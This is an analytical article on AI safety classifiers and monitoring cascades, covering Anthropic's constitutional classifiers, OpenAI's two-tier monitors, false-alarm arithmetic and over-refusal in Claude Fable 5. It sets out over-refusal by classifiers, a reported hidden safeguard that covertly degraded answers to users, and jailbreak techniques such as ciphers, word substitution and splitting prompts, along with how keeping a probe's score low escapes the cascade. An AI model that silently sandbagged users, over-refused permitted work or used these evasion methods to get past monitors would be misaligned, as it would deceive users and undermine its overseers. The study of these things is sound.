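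The classifiers increased the computing required by 23.7%, and they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. The increase in refusals wasn't statistically significant. If 1 conversation in 100,000 were harmful, there would be a 95% chance that the sample contained none, in which case every extra refusal would be a false alarm.

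The increase was larger for chemistry questions and also depended on how much the constitution forbade. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader list of weapons, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%.

Anthropic then ran a week-long public test in February 2025, inviting people to attack a system protected by the new technique. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The most effective methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. Unlike real attackers, the participants had an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, which it would not do in practice.

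### The 2026 successor

Attackers exposed a weakness in the design by substituting words, since an output classifier that sees only the answer can't detect that "food flavorings" stands for the ingredients of a weapon. They also hid a forbidden question in pieces across a long computer program and told the model to put it together, which got the question past the input classifier. These tricks make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, one cut the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. The gap between those two figures suggests that attackers could find other tricks that reduce accuracy less.

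Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. It resisted attacks better but needed 50% more compute. To reduce this, they built a cascade in which a first classifier that needs little compute checks everything and passes only what it flags to a more accurate one.

The final version uses a linear probe as its first stage. As Claude writes, it computes many numbers, called activations, and the probe is a weighted sum of them. In an example with Google's open models, a probe needs about 1/20,000 as much calculation per token as a small separate classifier. If the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to the second classifier and bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, with a weight of 55% on the probe and 45% on the classifier.

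Cunningham and colleagues ran this version on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The table compares this system with the earlier designs. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

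| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is very large. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the remaining overhead at about 1% for Claude Opus 4.

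The fall in refusals is harder to measure. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% is a share of conversations and came from a classifier for chemical weapons alone, while the 0.05% is a share of queries and covers all four kinds of weapon. The drop is even larger if the baseline is the 1.74% for the broader constitution. It is less than a third if the baseline is the 0.073% in the table, which Cunningham and colleagues got by rebuilding the older design and running it on real traffic. The two intermediate systems in the table refused less than the final one. The table's comparison is also imperfect, because the systems protected different Claude models and so received different traffic. But it covers the same kinds of weapon throughout, which makes 0.073% the best of the three baselines.

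The jailbreak rates rest on very few cases. Testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the older design, 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, 5 in 569,000 on the two-stage cascade and 1 in 198,000 on the final version. If the final version were as vulnerable as the older design, 198,000 independent attempts would produce an average of 3.7 serious jailbreaks, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The final version is therefore probably more robust than the older design, but the results can't show that it is more robust than the cascade before it.

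No one found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Nobody in the bounty programme had found one that got fully detailed answers from the two-stage cascade either. Expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### How the error rates of two stages combine

In a cascade, the system flags an item only if the first stage escalates it and the second stage then confirms it. The rates multiply:

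detection rate = d₁ × d₂

false-alarm rate = f₁ × f₂

Here d₁ and f₁ are the first stage's rates on all traffic, while d₂ and f₂ are the second stage's rates on escalated items only. The second stage's flag rate is also a share of escalated items. If 5.5% of traffic goes to the second stage and the system flags 0.05% of all traffic, the second stage flags 0.05/5.5, or about 0.9%, of what it receives. It clears the other 99%, and those users never learn that the probe escalated their traffic.

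The next table shows how a system with these flag rates would handle ten million exchanges. It uses three assumed figures, none of which Anthropic has published: 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the probe catches 98% of harmful exchanges, and the second stage confirms 95% of those the probe catches.

| | Exchanges | Harmful ones | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 10,000,000 | 100 | 0.001% |
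| Escalated by the probe | 550,000 | 98 | 0.018% |
| Flagged after the second stage | 5,000 | 93 | 1.9% |

The probe raises the share of harmful exchanges about 18-fold in what it passes to the second stage, which raises it about another 100-fold. If the probe blocked everything it flagged, it would stop 550,000 exchanges to catch 98 harmful ones. That error rate is acceptable in a first stage because its false alarms only require some extra computing.

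Multiplying the two stages' individual false-positive rates gives the cascade's rate only if the stages make their mistakes independently. Suppose the first stage escalates 5.5% of harmless traffic and the second, run alone, would flag 0.1%. If their mistakes were independent, the cascade would flag 0.0055% of harmless traffic. If the first stage escalated everything that the second would flag, the cascade would flag the full 0.1%, and the first stage would have prevented no false alarms.

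Anthropic's systems seem to be close to the second case. The exchange classifier alone refused 0.038% of real traffic. The two-stage cascade refused 0.036%, with a first stage that sent about 10% of traffic to the second, and a second stage calibrated to the same rate as the exchange classifier, 0.1% of WildChat. If the two stages had made mistakes independently, the cascade would have refused nearer 0.004%. The comparison is rough because the classifiers came from different versions of Claude and some of the refused exchanges must have been harmful. Still, it suggests that both stages react to much the same exchanges, so the cascade made the system cheaper to run without preventing many refusals of harmless users.

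In the two-stage cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated a tenth of the traffic. The cascade therefore used about 1/3 + 1/10, or 43%, of the compute the second classifier would need to check everything. A probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of the traffic, so the total falls to about 5.5%. That is about an eighth of the earlier cascade's compute, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

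Averaging the scores uses independence in another way, because when the probe and the classifier make different mistakes, one score can offset the error in the other. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores on jailbreak attempts correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. They also found that averaging the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than averaging two classifiers. But the system averages scores only for exchanges that the probe escalates. If an attacker keeps the probe's score low, the second classifier never runs, so the system's detection rate can't exceed the probe's.

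### The precision that a flag rate implies

A published flag rate puts a limit on precision, even if the developer reveals nothing else. The denominator in Bayes' theorem is simply the flag rate, so

precision = base rate × detection rate / flag rate

Precision can't exceed the base rate divided by the flag rate, because the detection rate can't exceed 100%. The table gives this maximum for three of Anthropic's systems, with the 0.38-point rise in refusals used as a flag rate.

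| Base rate | Flag rate 0.05% (2026 system) | Flag rate 0.38% (2025 system) | Flag rate 44% (prototype) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 26% | 0.23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 2.6% | 0.023% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 0.26% | 0.0023% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 0.026% | 0.00023% |

The 2026 system flags 1 request in 2,000. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, at least 49 of every 50 flagged requests are harmless. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, at least 4 in 5 flagged requests are harmless. If 1 in 1,000 is harmful, the system must miss at least half of the harmful requests, because there are twice as many of them as it flags in total.

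Anthropic has not published the base rate, so outsiders cannot tell which row applies or how far the flag rate differs from the false-alarm rate. Anthropic's summary calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the proportion of all queries refused, which includes correct refusals. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000 the difference is small, because the false-alarm rate would be at least 0.049%. If 1 request in 2,500 were harmful and the system caught them all, the false-alarm rate would be only 0.01%, and four in five flags would be correct.

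The base rate also depends on what counts as harmful, as it did for the alerts at the Illinois computing centre. Under the constitution, a student who asks out of curiosity how to purify a restricted chemical has made a harmful request. If a request is harmful only when the person intends to make a weapon, the base rate must be much lower, and so must the precision.

A developer could estimate precision by having experts read a random sample of flagged exchanges. The detection rate is much harder to measure in real use. In the example of ten million exchanges, the system missed 7 harmful ones among the nearly ten million it let through, so a reviewer would have to read about 1.4 million exchanges, on average, to find one miss. Developers instead use red-teaming and artificial attacks, which measure how well the system detects the attacks that testers think of.

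A classifier with a precision of 2% can still be worth using. It blocks 49 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops, which is better than having no classifier if the harm prevented is more than 49 times as bad as a needless refusal. That is plausibly true of serious help with a biological weapon. But precision this low rules out having people check each flag before a request is blocked. A service with 100 million exchanges a day would flag 50,000 of them, and reviewing those at ten minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours a day.

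OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains the closest thing to a published base rate. OpenAI had the new model regenerate the last answer in past ChatGPT conversations, then used an automatic grader to count answers that broke its rules. It estimated that 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would violate the harassment policy, compared with about 70 for sexual content and 20 for answers about mental health.

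These figures don't directly give the base rate of weapons requests, because they cover other subjects and count bad answers rather than bad requests, many of which a model refuses. The base-rate problem also affects the grader's labels. If the grader wrongly marked just 1 harmless answer in 10,000 as harassment, it would produce 10 false cases per 100,000 answers, more than the 8.6 it marked in total. OpenAI acknowledges that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

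### OpenAI's two-tier monitors

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage filters by topic. In 2025, OpenAI applied a two-tier system to all traffic from ChatGPT Agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer. In the GPT-5.6 version, a fast classifier detects whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second, reasoning model determines which threat category, if any, the answer falls into, and blocks answers it classifies as high-risk.

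The two larger GPT-5.6 models also have classifiers that monitor their activations. If they detect signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. A false alarm in the first stage therefore causes a short delay for the user.

A topic filter raises the base rate of harmful requests among those that reach the second model. Suppose 1% of requests concern biology, and these include all the harmful ones, which ask for biological weapons. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful overall, then 1 in 1,000 of those that reach the second model is harmful. The second model can therefore have a false-alarm rate a hundred times that of a classifier that judges all traffic, with the same precision. But all of its false alarms fall on people who ask about biology.

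OpenAI reports these detection rates for the complete system:

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Checking the answer | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

If "overall" means that at least one of the two checks caught the case, these figures again show that the checks often miss the same cases. If their misses were independent, the two checks together would catch 98.7% of the biology cases and 94.9% of the cybersecurity cases. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the answer added less than one percentage point to the share of cases caught.

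The test cases were deliberately difficult and included borderline conversations from real traffic as well as artificial ones, so the detection rate on ordinary misuse could be higher. Determined attackers were much more successful. Britain's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of pre-release testing, often within hours, though its testers, unlike real attackers, could see the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected to find more.

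OpenAI gives no precision or false-alarm rate alongside these figures. It says the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models, and that this can inconvenience harmless users. If the amount and definition of misuse had stayed the same, and the earlier safeguards already caught half of it, the new ones could at most have doubled the number of true alarms. Precision would then have fallen to at most a fifth of its earlier level. Some of the increase probably reflects a wider definition, because OpenAI also restricts some work that has both defensive and offensive uses, and gives verified users more access to it.

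OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the company released its next major model, warned users that the safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity.

### What a balanced benchmark hides

Tests of safety classifiers often contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so the precision they measure has to be adjusted for the base rate before it applies to real traffic. Abbasi and colleagues assumed a 2% attack rate, and Chegini and colleagues capped false alarms at 1%. These figures are more realistic, but both are still high for a public chatbot. If only 1 in 100,000 requests were an attack, a rate 2,000 times lower than 2%, a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would have a precision of at most 0.1%. Cunningham and colleagues used a false-alarm limit of 0.1%, ten times stricter than Chegini and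 colleagues' cap.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test that can be adjusted in the same way. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats, sent harmful and harmless requests to protected versions of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. It counted a request as refused if the system blocked it or if the answer was judged to be of no real help, so the results reflect the models' own refusals as well as the classifiers' blocks. The precision figures below follow from the test's two measured rates.

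| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| Precision if half of requests are harmful | 98.5% | 94.6% |
| Precision if 1 in 1,000 is harmful | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| Precision if 1 in 100,000 is harmful | 0.07% | 0.02% |

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, Astra refuses 17 more of every 100 harmful requests than Sol does, and its precision is only four points lower. But if 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, Sol refuses about 15 harmless requests for each harmful one it refuses, and Astra refuses about 57. Whether the extra refusals are justified depends on how much harm a missed request could do, and OpenAI considers Astra more dangerous than Sol, at least in cybersecurity.

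The last row is too pessimistic for ChatGPT as a whole. Harmless requests in a biology test are presumably more like forbidden ones than a request for a recipe, which a topic filter would let through without further checks. The row for 1 in 1,000 better reflects what biologists might experience, if harmful requests are about that common among questions on their subject. With Astra, nearly 1 in 20 of their harmless requests would be refused if they resembled those in SecureBio's test, although the refusal rate across all of ChatGPT's traffic might be tiny.

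## Why harmless requests get refused, and the Claude Fable 5 safeguards of 2026

A biologist who gets a refusal to a harmless question usually can't tell what caused it. The developer may have set the threshold low on purpose, or trained the classifier on a far higher share of harmful requests than real users send. The classifier may have reacted to an alarming word, or the developer may have blocked a whole field because some of the work in it is dangerous. Only the low threshold and the skewed training data are related to how rare harmful requests are. Reacting to alarming words and blocking whole fields would cause over-refusal even if half of all requests were harmful.

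### Low thresholds and skewed training data

A developer who considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal should block any request with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. About 999 in 1,000 requests right at that threshold are harmless, and the developer knowingly blocks them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about a model the company had released that June, calls the probably harmless requests that are blocked the safety margin.

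Skewed training data can cause unintended refusals. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 100,000 requests contains about ten harmful ones, which is too few to learn from. Developers therefore add harmful examples, often until they make up half of the data, and the classifier's scores then reflect that proportion.

Let π be the share of harmful examples in the training data and s the classifier's score for a request. Suppose the scores are accurate on the training data, so that 99% of the examples scored at 99% really are harmful. By Bayes' theorem,

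s/(1 − s) = π/(1 − π) × likelihood ratio

With balanced data, π/(1 − π) is 1, so a score of 99% means a likelihood ratio of 99. Elkan's correction for a new base rate then divides out the training odds and multiplies by the real ones:

real odds = s/(1 − s) × (1 − π)/π × p/(1 − p)

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, this gives odds of 99 × 1 × 1/9,999 = 1/101, or a probability of 0.98%. A request that the classifier scores at 99% therefore has about a 1% chance of being harmful, the same as the chance that a patient who tested positive was ill in Axelsson's example.

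| Score learned on balanced data | Likelihood ratio | Real chance of harm at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.001% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.01% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.09% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.98% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 9.1% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 50% |

A developer who reads these scores as real probabilities will choose a much wider safety margin than intended. Suppose the developer lowers the threshold from 50% to 10%, accepting nine needless refusals to stop one more harmful request. Among requests that score 10% in real traffic, there are about 90,000 harmless ones for every harmful one.

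Fixing this doesn't require retraining. The correction lowers every score but leaves their order unchanged, so the developer can get the same result by moving the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues avoided the problem by setting the threshold at whatever score flagged 0.1% of WildChat.

The correction can also underestimate the chance of harm, because it assumes that the harmless training examples resemble harmless traffic. Developers often pick harmless examples that look dangerous, so that the classifier learns to distinguish them from harmful ones. Suppose only 1% of harmless traffic looks like those examples, and the rest never gets a score as high as 99%. That score is then 100 times rarer in harmless traffic than among the harmless training examples, so the likelihood ratio is 9,900 and the real chance of harm is about 50%.

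### Alarming words and blocked fields

A classifier may also learn to rely on words that are common in harmful requests. It might then block a programmer who asks how to kill a process, which means stopping a program. Training on more examples of such phrases can remove this error without letting more harmful requests through, because "kill" is hardly evidence of harm once the classifier considers the rest of the sentence.

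Text that the user never typed can trigger a block. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories.

If a developer sets a classifier to block a whole field, it can block harmless requests even when it works as intended. In July 2026, Anthropic published the rules for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. Many cybersecurity techniques are dual-use, meaning both attackers and defenders need them.

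| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, developing malware, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing captured malware | Allow, though the margin catches some |

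An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. A security company has a legitimate reason to write one when a client hires it to break into the client's systems, but Fable 5 should refuse to help. Anthropic explains that the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and with whose permission. If an attacker and a hired tester type the same request, its text has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them, so even a perfect reader of text would need outside information, such as proof of the tester's identity, to tell them apart.

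These rules also affect what counts as a false positive. Anthropic counts a refusal as a false positive only if the classifier wasn't meant to block the request. It therefore doesn't count the refusal of the hired tester's request, although the tester would.

### Refusals trained into the model itself

Developers also train the model itself to refuse, rewarding it for refusing harmful example requests and answering the rest. If nearly every training example that mentions explosives ends in a refusal, the model may refuse to explain how a quarry blasts rock. Developers usually correct this by training the model on more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They can't adjust a threshold instead, because the model gives only an answer or a refusal, with no separate score.

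The model's own refusals add to the classifier's, just as false alarms add up across the layers of an antivirus product. Early tests of over-refusal measured only the model's refusals. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 safe prompts, many of which use an alarming word in a harmless sense, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. OR-Bench, published in 2024, has 80,000 harmless prompts that a language model made by rewriting harmful ones. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9.

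More recent models do much better on this kind of prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, reports that the underlying model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. The trade-off that OR-Bench found may therefore remain.

Most over-refusal in Fable therefore comes from its classifiers. To measure it, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related sessions with two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's did, but more than the classifiers of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which are less heavily guarded. Real sessions are better evidence than invented prompts, but the labels depend on a language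 model's judgement, and the sample would miss security workers who had already given up on Claude.

Fable 5.1's classifiers got the highest possible score on a separate set of harmful cybersecurity requests. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether they need such a wide margin, because classifiers with a higher threshold might have caught all the same requests.

### The June launch and the hidden safeguard

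Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run important infrastructure. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. When a classifier was triggered, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user got a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

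The company admitted that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would catch some harmless requests. It reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Biology was the most heavily restricted field. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough. It worried about well-funded groups seeking help with risky research, and about how much laboratory work the models could now do. Mythos 5 could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, which helps with designing gene therapies but might also help someone design a dangerous virus. Fable 5 therefore passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic later described this as a deliberate choice to launch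 with "almost all biology queries blocked".

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users couldn't see. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the launch system card's description of it. If a request concerned the development of frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train one, the system would make Fable less effective, for instance by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activations. It would not tell the user or switch to another model.

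Ready, who runs a small travel company and trains some of its AI components, objected that ordinary software firms now do work that only AI laboratories used to do. A developer who got bad advice from Claude could no longer tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem had no solution, or the safeguard had interfered.

According to Ready, Anthropic put the share of developers affected at 0.03%. At that rate, most developers who blamed the safeguard for bad advice would be wrong. If Claude gave bad advice to all of the affected developers and 5% of the others, the safeguard would explain only about 0.6% of the cases. The chance would be higher for someone who trains models, but nobody outside Anthropic could say by how much. Because the safeguard is hidden, users also can't report its false alarms, so the company doesn't learn about them.

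Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces its apology and explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time, because attackers can probe it to find out what triggers it. A hidden safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, so the company had expected to launch sooner with very few false positives. It now considered this "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they did in other fields.

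The explanation is plausible, since an attacker who gets no feedback can't easily adapt. But withholding feedback to keep the false-positive rate low also made every mistake undetectable. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, which had criticised the policy, credited Anthropic with changing it quickly but said the change didn't fully repair the broken trust. Willison wanted the company to stop refusing such requests altogether.

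### The classifier that followed Amazon's report

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In response to their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

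Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company concluded that the method had reached only the safety margin, not the abilities that set Fable 5 apart.

Anthropic trained a new classifier against the method anyway, working with the government. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the classifier blocked the method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

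The 99% is a detection rate for a single known method, measured after Anthropic had trained the classifier to catch it. Anthropic didn't publish how much false alarms increased, but coding is so common that even a small increase could affect many people.

By Anthropic's own account, the classifier also prevented very little harm, because attackers could get the same help from other models. The cost rule therefore calls for a high threshold. Counting the risk of another government order that takes the model away from everyone as part of the cost of a miss could justify a lower one, but that cost does not depend on how much the blocked answer would help an attacker.

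### Retraining in August and September

Anthropic announced new biology safeguards on 7 August. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the constitution and retrained the classifier. Anthropic reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products in testing. Questions about laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork were much less likely to trigger a fallback.

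For every 100 biology fallbacks under the old rules, there were about 15 under the new ones, which gives a rough idea of the original classifier's precision. If the new classifier still caught every request that the new rules restrict, at most about 15 of the original 100 were such requests, so the original classifier's precision was about 15% or less by Anthropic's revised standard. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic checked only that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

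The 85% improvement didn't help most professional biologists. Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives the same 85% figure for the drop in how often the classifiers fire on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, which is a narrower measure than all biology-related fallbacks. Both figures can be right only if research requests made up a small share of the fallbacks or the figures come from different tests.

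Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September with new cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. In the same announcement, it said the new safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. The two measures differ because interventions also include correct blocks.

Part of the improvement came from a change in policy. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to have. Requests that were restricted only under the old rules no longer cause an intervention, even if the classifier is no better at telling attackers from defenders. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the 60% came from the new policy and how much from a better classifier.

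Because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than its predecessor, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin while it worked on the classifiers, and it expected them to trigger more often than those of Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Anthropic reports a score of 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. When Fable's safeguards blocked a cybersecurity task, Opus 4.8 had to finish it. Some of those blocks were presumably intended, so the five-point gap reflects Anthropic's policy as well as the classifiers' mistakes.

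Customers had been asking for such changes. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests to AI models said its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. In *Claude Fable 5.1*, Kelly complains instead that developers can loosen or tighten their safeguards at any time and customers have no say. Kelly's company has an interest in this argument because it sells software that gives customers their own controls. But OpenAI did tighten its safeguards that week, and said it expected them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

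### The November pause

By the end of November, weaknesses in Anthropic's misuse classifiers were delaying its new models. In an essay quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

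In his statement, Amodei didn't specify whether the classifiers missed too many harmful requests, refused too many harmless ones, or both. Lowering the threshold would have reduced the misses, so the pause suggests that Anthropic found no threshold at which both kinds of error were acceptable. In June, the company had dealt with a similar problem in biology by blocking nearly the whole field. It couldn't do the same for programming without blocking much of what customers pay for.

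### From requests to sessions

Anthropic's published rates are hard to compare because they use different units. The system that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged 0.05% of requests, while Fable 5 fell back in up to 5% of sessions. The second rate is up to a hundred times higher, but much of that difference could come from counting sessions instead of requests.

If each request has a probability f of triggering a flag, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flag in a session of n requests is

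1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 0.05% and 100 requests, that is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or 4.9%.

| Flag rate per request | 10 requests | 100 requests | 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

The match between 4.9% and Anthropic's "less than 5%" is a coincidence. The 0.05% came from classifiers for weapons questions on an older model, while Fable 5's safeguards also covered cybersecurity and distillation. Anthropic hasn't said how many requests an average Fable session contains. If it were ten, a 5% rate per session would imply that about 0.5% of requests caused a fallback.

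Long sessions are becoming more common as people give models work that takes hours. If 0.05% of requests are flagged, someone who asks one question a day would see a flag about once every five and a half years, but a programmer whose AI agent makes 1,000 requests per session would have a 39% chance of seeing at least one in each session.

However, flags are rarely independent. A virologist may trigger ten in an afternoon while a novelist never triggers any. If affected sessions averaged ten flags each, a rate of 0.05% per request would affect only 0.5% of 100-request sessions. That is a smaller share than if flags were independent, but the same people would be interrupted repeatedly.

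A single flag can also affect later requests. After a fallback in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back. Anthropic warns that switching back may cause another fallback, because the original request is still in the conversation. If nobody switched back in sessions of 100 requests, a flag rate of 0.05% would leave the weaker model answering about 2.5% of all requests, fifty times the share the classifier flagged.

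### Who gets the refusals

An average over all users can hide very high refusal rates for a few of them. Suppose 4% of sessions concern biology or security and 95% of those lead to a fallback, while only 1% of other sessions do. The overall rate is then 0.04 × 95% + 0.96 × 1%, or about 4.8%. Anthropic could truthfully report a figure below 5% even though specialists in those fields could hardly use the model for their work.

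Independent testers found this pattern when Fable 5 came out. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects their results. In tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, Fable fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in the company's general index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the rate was about 35%. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

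Vals AI also scored the model twice, first counting Opus's replacement answers and then treating every refusal as a failure.

| Test | With replacement answers | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals AI's overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Refusals lowered Fable's score by only 0.2 points on the overall index but by 38 points on the GPQA Diamond science questions, where it dropped from second place to 94th. These are exam questions with known answers, so it is hard to see how answering them would help anyone build a weapon. Nearly all of those refusals were probably needless, even if the launch policy intended them.

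These figures describe the safeguards at launch, before the August retraining, and the test questions are not a representative sample of what people ask. But they show why someone who works in a laboratory could have a very different impression of the model from someone who reads that fallbacks occur in under 5% of sessions.

To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic also charges users for requests that its biology, distillation or AI-development classifiers block before the model answers. It doesn't charge for requests that its other classifiers block at that stage. The company chose those three because they had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. A low average rate doesn't help a toxicologist whose requests account for much of it, although Anthropic would count most of those blocks as correct.

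### Is the safety margin worth its cost?

Anthropic's best argument for the wide margin at launch is that making the biology classifier precise enough would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Blocking nearly all biology let the company release the model to everyone else immediately. Biologists still had Opus 4.8, so they were no worse off than they would have been during a delay. If Opus gives a useful answer, a false alarm deprives the user only of whatever Fable 5's answer would have added.

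The lower the base rate, the more the margin would have to achieve to justify interrupting harmless sessions. Suppose the safeguards triggered in 4% of sessions at launch and 1 session in 10,000 was a serious attempt at misuse. Even if they caught every attempt, they would have interrupted about 399 harmless sessions for each one. Those interruptions are worthwhile if an attempt has even a small chance of leading to a biological attack that Opus couldn't have helped with, but not if the attacker only wanted help finding a software flaw that other models would find too.

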